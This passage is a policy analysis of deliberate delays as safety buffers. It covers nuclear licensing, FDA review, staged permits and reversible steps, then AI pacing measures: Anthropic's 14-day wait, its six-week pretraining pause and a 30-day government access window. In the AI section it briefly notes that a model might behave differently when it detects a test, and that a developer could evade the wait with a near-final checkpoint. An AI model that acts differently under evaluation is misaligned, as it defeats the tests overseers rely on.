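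The cost of a delay to the reactor company depends on when it comes. The plant in the earlier example costs $10 billion to build and is worth $12 billion when finished. At an interest rate of 8%, a two-year delay before construction costs the company about $285 million, because a $2 billion gain arrives two years later. If the company has already spent $8 billion, the same delay costs about $1.4 billion.

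Whether $285 million is a good price for keeping the two years depends on how people use them. In the starting case of the earlier formula, a lead time of four years stops 31% of dangerous plans, and halving it by cutting study and waiting equally lowers this to 17%. If one plan in a hundred is dangerous, keeping the two years is worthwhile when a dangerous plan would do at least $210 billion of harm, slightly more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident. If the two years contain only waiting, removing them lowers the protection by less than three percentage points, and the harm would have to be about $1 trillion to justify keeping them. Counting the public's loss of electricity would raise both thresholds, but the one for waiting alone would still be about five times as high.

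### How much of the delay is idle

Reformers argue that most delay is waiting time and that governments can remove it without losing protection. Marginal Revolution makes this case about the FDA before 1992, when millions of dollars of investment sat idle because the agency lacked a reviewer who would have cost far less.

Generic drugs are probably the reformers' best example. They are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, so doctors already have years of experience with them. The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on each application, but by 2015 thousands were pending and the median approval took 42 months. Reviewers have to check that the copy is equivalent and that the factory is sound, but this does not take three and a half years. The delay kept prices high for patients. Mulligan cites an FDA finding that a single generic sells for only 6% less than the original, while two generics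 bring the discount to 48%. New fees in 2012 didn't shorten the queue at first, but approvals rose from 54 to 73 a month after new leaders made competition a priority in 2017.

Defenders of slow review reply that deadlines in practice also reduce how closely staff examine applications. Agency managers cannot make an applicant answer sooner or finish its valve tests, but they can tell their own staff to ask fewer questions. The Harvard research on FDA deadlines and the staff complaints about the priority vouchers both support this view, although the FDA disputed the Harvard data.

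Each side may be right about a different agency. The 1992 law gave the FDA both deadlines and money for more reviewers, so its good results do not show what deadlines do without extra staff. The NRC now has stricter deadlines and about 500 fewer people than two years ago, so the favourable estimates for the FDA are weak evidence that the NRC's reforms are safe.

Timesheets would help show whether a faster review has cut waiting or scrutiny. If an agency halves its review time while its staff spend as many hours as before on each application, it has mostly cut waiting. If the hours fall too, the agency needs to show that better tools or simpler designs explain the drop. A record of when reviewers found each serious fault, and what they were doing at the time, would also help. A fault that comes to light late in a review, as NuScale's boron problem did, could mean that reviewers need the time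 or that they should have looked at that subject sooner.

The most direct evidence would come from planting known errors in practice applications and giving those applications to teams with different deadlines. Airport security agencies test their screeners similarly by sending people through with fake weapons. An agency could also apply a deadline to a random half of its applications and compare later safety problems. That might work for drugs, but there are too few new reactors to get an answer within decades.

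### Four kinds of deliberate delay

A government that wanted to keep some delay for safety could set a fixed waiting period. American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. A fixed period adds only waiting time unless somebody has the duty and the staff to examine the plan. Even an idle period at the end of a review gives people time to react to a late discovery. In the starting case of the formula, adding six idle months raises the share of dangerous plans stopped from 31% to about 34%. The wait delays harmless plans as much as dangerous ones. A sponsor could evade the rule by starting the clock with a rough design and changing it later, or could use the time to sign contracts that make stopping expensive.

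Staged approval lets a sponsor start small and expand only if the first deployment goes well, which gives more time to observe the effects. California requires separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, when the company had fewer than a thousand driverless cars. Cruise later admitted filing a false report about the crash. A sponsor can undermine staged approval by hiding what happened in the early stages, or by choosing unusually easy conditions for them. The main drawback of staging is that the sponsor runs a small, unprofitable operation for longer and most customers have to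 wait. Small deployments also miss rare harms, and they offer little protection against anything that reproduces, such as cane toads.

A permit that expires unless the regulator renews it gives reviewers more time to examine the plant after it has started operating. This is too late for a danger that appears on the first day, but reviewers can use real operating records. A renewal in year ten would let inspectors measure the reactor's corroding pipe two years before it fails. The sponsor would have to show that the plant was still safe, whereas an agency that wants to revoke a permit usually has to show that the plant is dangerous. Letting a permit expire might also avoid the new limits on withdrawing permits, because the agency would not be revoking anything.

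Under such a rule, lenders would probably want their money back before the permit could lapse. Repaying $6 billion at 6% interest costs about $815 million a year over ten years, compared with $523 million over twenty. Sponsors can also keep operating past the expiry date, because American law keeps an old licence in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. The Indian Point 2 reactor near New York City ran this way for five years until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed its licence in 2018.

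Governments could also preserve the power to stop a plan by requiring early steps to be reversible. This may add time only where the means to undo a step must be built. At the Teton Dam, a rule that the main outlet had to work before anyone filled the reservoir would have given the engineers a way to lower the water. The British company Oxitec has released mosquitoes in Florida with a gene that kills their female offspring, so the gene should die out within a few generations if releases stop. The drawback is that the company has to keep releasing them. In the earlier formula, if the power to stop doesn't decline, the share of dangerous plans stopped rises from 22% to 31%.

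A sponsor could evade this rule by calling a step reversible when nobody would pay to reverse it. Regulators could require the sponsor to demonstrate the reversal or set aside money for it before taking the step. The NRC already requires reactor licensees to set aside money for dismantling their reactors.

For most physical projects, small first deployments and reversible early steps, much as Collingridge recommended, look like better value than a fixed wait.

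### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next one

Software has almost no implementation chain, so an AI developer that wants a safety buffer has to create one. Anthropic began doing so in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has personal reasons to dislike delay. He mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he argues for slowing AI's improvement so that work on preventing its risks can keep up.

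*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it.

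The table gives the medians from the AI Futures Project's modelling of how far such measures would push back later milestones (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Both waiting-period estimates assume that developers apply the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
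|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They contrast these results with Amodei's hope that pacing might provide an extra year or two. Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes for illustration that six more generations of models would follow once AI systems start improving themselves, in which case the 14-day waits would total twelve weeks.

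These estimates measure lead time, but the value of the 14 days as a buffer depends on what people do with them. Testers can run a model through every test they have already built, and can run far more tests at once than drug researchers can. By the rule of three, three million automated conversations without a particular failure would put its rate below one in a million. That limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Two weeks is too short to see how a model behaves on a month-long project, or to find flaws in its research that appear only when others build on it.

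The commitment bars one use of the model and does not itself require testing. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who could use the time to examine the model. But the company decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. It could also evade the wait, without violating the commitment's wording, by doing more of its research with a version of the model saved shortly before training ends.

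### The six-week training delay

Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over a rival while its other research continues and makes up most of the lost time.

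Amodei says the delay is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving to alignment and related work. In six weeks, a hundred people can do about twelve person-years of work, enough to fix known security weaknesses and test some changes to training. They can't examine the next model because it doesn't exist yet.

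Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can catch up. The company judges its own progress and will continue the pause if it is not satisfied by January. A pause that ends when engineers meet a standard is better than one that ends on a fixed date, provided somebody can judge whether they have met it. Lifland doubts that anyone can yet do this without contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing AI risks is too immature.

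### Thirty days of government access

The American executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to certain advanced models for at most 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The government had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

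The order calls for classified tests of a model's cybersecurity capabilities. A month is long enough to find out whether a model can break into prepared test networks, and perhaps to warn the owners of the most exposed systems, but it may not be long enough for them to repair every weakness the model finds. A study of whether a model helps people do dangerous laboratory work could easily take longer, and the order doesn't call for such a study. The period also comes before outside release, so it doesn't cover the developer's internal use of the model.

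The order gives officials no power to stop a release and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s ... AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that the government had still not published the framework and that nobody outside government could be sure which models it covered. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 30 days officials spend examining a model, or what result would lead them to ask for more time.
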